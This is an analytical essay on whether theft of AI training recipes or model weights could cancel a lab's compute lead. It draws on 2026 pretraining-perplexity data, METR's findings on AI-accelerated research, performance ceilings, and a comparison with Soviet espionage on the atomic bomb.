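Stealing weights improves the best model available to the rival but not the rival's ability to train models. The rival's compute and recipe are the same as before, so the lead, measured as a ratio, is still 30.

### Spending everything on one run

A tenfold gap in total compute need not mean a tenfold gap in a particular training run. Denain and Wu estimate that about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. Suppose a rival has a tenth of OpenAI's compute and puts half of it into one run. That run gets the equivalent of 5% of OpenAI's total, compared with OpenAI's 7%, so the gap is 1.4-fold. With equal recipes, the rival is only about a month and a half behind.

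Stolen recipes make this gamble possible, because a lab that puts half its compute into a single run can do few experiments of its own. A recipe gap of 3 would otherwise leave the rival more than six months behind. The theft puts it in the range Aschenbrenner describes as a neck-and-neck race, even though it has only a tenth of the chips.

A rival that put most of its compute into one run would need enough of its chips in one place, and would have little compute left for customers or for the next generation of methods. The leader could restore the tenfold gap by putting half of its own compute into one run, though it would have to notice the danger in time and accept worse service for its customers. A rival that cares only about reaching one capability first could well accept these drawbacks, so concentrating compute in one run is the most plausible way for a theft of recipes to cancel a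 compute lead, at least for one model.

### Whether the leaders were years ahead

If American labs had recipes 10 or 100 times as efficient as those of Chinese labs, as well as more chips, Chinese models should be far behind. In 2026, by Epoch AI's measures, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to nine months behind the best closed ones. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, that lag corresponds to a 2.5- to 7.6-fold gap in effective compute. A tenfold compute gap alone would produce a 10-month lag, so the measured lag is too short for a tenfold recipe gap, let alone a hundredfold one.

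Other causes may explain some of the closeness. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, which may help as much as having several times the compute. The compute gap is also smaller for individual training runs than for total budgets, and American labs keep their best models to themselves for a while.

The recipes may also have leaked already. Aschenbrenner predicted in mid-2024 that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months, and *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. If the recipes have leaked, the short lag is what remains after the theft, as the formula predicts. Nobody has publicly documented a theft on that scale, and the ordinary movement of ideas and people would have the same effect. The evidence therefore shows that the recipe gap is small in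 2026, but not how large it would be if the labs could keep their secrets.

The new method Aschenbrenner expected arrived as reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rival with the same pretraining but without this method would have been far behind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities accelerated around the time these models appeared, although labs made several changes in the same few months and one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

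Other labs followed within months, helped by knowing that the idea worked, so the basic secret was not much of a barrier, though the details may have been a bigger one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If both cases reflect the same method, Anthropic needed about a year longer to get the full benefit of an idea that everyone knew, even though it was one of the labs best placed to copy it. A year's delay is much less than the two to four years that a factor of 10 to 100 requires, but it is more than the gap between the labs' products would suggest.

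### OpenAI's pretraining data

In November 2026 OpenAI released the first detailed record of a leading lab's progress in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining only. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower number means better prediction.

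METR, an organisation that tests AI models, analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of 17% a year afterwards.

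This pattern is surprising because scaling laws imply that steady growth in effective compute should flatten the curve over time, not steepen it, since each tenfold increase removes only a share of the remaining error. Something must have raised OpenAI's effective compute much faster than usual. If it was a burst of new methods, OpenAI's secrets became much more valuable to a thief in 2026, but not if it was a burst of compute.

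The obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI was making up for its own delays. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in the curve. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the compute it had accumulated in a few increasingly large runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is certainly true.

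At the usual rates, two years of recipe progress multiplies effective compute by 9, and two years of compute growth multiplies it by 25. Gaining both in a few months would multiply it by 225, enough for a very sharp break. OpenAI's data also fit this story. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

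If gw is right, a thief who took OpenAI's pretraining know-how in late 2025 would have got methods that OpenAI had not yet managed to use at full scale. A rival with enough chips and a working system for large runs could have used them at that scale before OpenAI did. A rival with a tenth of the compute would have gained the factor of 9 but not the factor of 25.

Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two factors. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would separate them, but OpenAI has not published one. There are also doubts about the data. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was small. The newer models also split text into tokens differently from the oldest ones.

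The data can't show the recipe gap between labs either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in the measure, including that it is hard to compare across labs and that it misses advances outside pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve in December, also makes the second point, since reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

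The labs' behaviour suggests they think know-how is worth protecting from well-equipped rivals. Pachocki writes that publishing the figures took some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic went further when it let METR study how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is weak evidence that the know-how is valuable, since a company loses almost nothing by deleting a paragraph.

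### When compute produces recipes

So far the compute gap and the recipe gap have been independent. That would change if AI did much of the research, because a lab with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments, and would find more methods. In April 2026 Epoch AI called this a wildcard and thought the gains were noticeable but not yet game-changing.

More recently, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which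 is a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI rather than more compute.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that growth in training compute did not speed up. If effective compute normally grows fifteenfold a year, doubling the pace of capability progress requires 225-fold growth. If training compute still grows fivefold, recipes must be improving 45-fold a year, compared with threefold before. This figure is crude because it treats capability progress as proportional to the logarithm of effective compute and applies a general trend to one company.

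Recipe progress of 45-fold a year would nonetheless make Aschenbrenner's numbers work. A lead of about seven months in recipes would be worth 10 times the compute, and a lead of 15 months would be worth 100 times, so a leader would no longer have to be years ahead to gain that much. Recipes would also account for 70% of the growth in effective compute, up from 40%, so a thief could take the larger part of a lead.

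Suppose the leader's recipes improve 45-fold a year because it has plenty of compute for AI researchers, while a rival with a tenth of the compute improves its recipes threefold. The recipe gap then widens 15-fold a year. A single theft closes the gap, but it is back to 15-fold a year later. Continuous access to the leader's recipes keeps it closed, in effect giving the rival the results of the leader's research compute without owning any of it. The rival would still have a tenth of the leader's compute, but if effective compute grows 225-fold a year, that puts it only five months behind.

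When AI does the research, a compute lead turns into a recipe lead, and recipes are much easier to steal than chips. The lead also lasts fewer months, although more progress happens in each month. Secrecy is therefore more valuable to the leader than it was when people did the research, and a source inside the lab is more valuable to the thief than any single theft of documents.

The calculation could be wrong if AI systems doing research didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. nostalgebraist questions whether they did, since OpenAI had a similar acceleration in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. Each lab sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may just have adopted reinforcement learning later. That would still be an advance in recipes, but a method that every lab eventually adopts doesn't keep widening the gap between them.

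The other problem is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. The findings don't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times the present pace. If many methods depend on scale, the leader's larger runs would also reveal methods that the rival could not find and might not be able to use. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

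### Where a lead runs out

A compute lead stops being an advantage when more effective compute no longer makes a model better at what people want. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. As the leader approaches it, further efficiency gains help the leader very little but help the followers a lot.

Suppose a job needs an effective compute of 1,000, and more than that doesn't improve the result. The leader has 3,000 and the rival has 100, so the leader is 30 times ahead, but the rival needs only a tenfold increase to do this job equally well. At the usual rate, that takes about 10 months. If the rival steals the leader's recipes, its effective compute rises to 300 and the rest takes a little over five months. Either way, the leader then has no advantage in this job, however many chips it adds.

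Whether AI has such ceilings depends on the job. Reading handwriting has one, and finding the flaws in a given piece of software probably does too, since the number of flaws is finite. Designing a working weapon may also have one, in which case being first is very valuable for a while and then much less so.

Competition can keep a small advantage valuable even when performance is near a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give trading, law and entertainment as examples where the slightly better model may take most of the reward. They add that an early leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because of its size and its users' reasons to stay together. Stealing a recipe or a model's weights wouldn't give a thief that size or user base.

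Pretraining has a ceiling in principle, because no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows where that ceiling is, which is another weakness of the measure that Pachocki concedes. OpenAI's recent models show no sign of being close to it. General research ability, the capability that most concerns people who worry about leads, shows no sign of a ceiling either.

### Stolen plans and scarce uranium

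The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a state stealing a recipe while lacking the material to use it. The bomb's design corresponds roughly to a training recipe, and uranium and the plutonium made from it correspond to compute. The historian David Holloway covers the case in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project was very successful, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb more than four years after the Americans tested theirs. Soviet intelligence had reports on British and American work from 1941. In June 1945, several weeks before the American test, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a copy of that bomb on 29 August 1949.

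Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the espionage, so the stolen information saved perhaps one or two years. That is a large saving, but the United States still kept a four-year lead. The information had also helped little before August 1945, when Stalin gave the project full priority after Hiroshima, because Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, had excellent stolen reports but very little uranium.

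The supply of uranium set the pace for most of what followed. The Soviet Union had hardly any developed mines in 1945. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany that year found over 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year. That one find thus saved roughly half as much time as all the espionage, or possibly as much. Kurchatov's team started a small experimental reactor in December 1946. The first reactor able to produce plutonium in quantity followed in June 1948, three years after the Soviets obtained the design.

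General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had tried to prevent this by buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore. He believed the Soviet Union had almost none and might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Denying the Soviet Union ore delayed its bomb by more time than the stolen design saved, but by much less than Groves expected, because it found ore in Central Asia and took more from mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia.

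The Soviet test affected the American lead differently in each of the three senses. The United States had still been first by four years. It also kept a large lead in numbers, with well over a hundred bombs by the end of 1949 against a handful at most for the Soviet Union. But a few Soviet bombs were enough to change what the United States could safely do, so the remaining lead was worth much less than the ratio suggests. The same is true in AI of a capability for which reaching a threshold matters more than how far one gets beyond it.

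A stolen recipe is harder to use for a bomb than for an AI model. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium to explode, but a thief with a tenth of the lab's compute can still train a useful, though worse, model. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen information by repeating measurements and calculations, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, distrusted it, but a thief with a lab's training code can test it by running it.

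Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the same history, citing a case in which a secret was kept. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard urged him not to publish them. German physicists then mismeasured graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project had many other problems. But the episode shows that some secrets can help a rival avoid a shortage, while others only help it make better use of what it has.

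Stealing a recipe that let a lab do without most of its chips could cancel a compute lead for a task with a ceiling. The closest example in 2026 is Magic's report of matching an open model's pretraining with about one-fiftieth of the compute. A rival with ten times as many chips could use the same recipe and still train with ten times as much compute.
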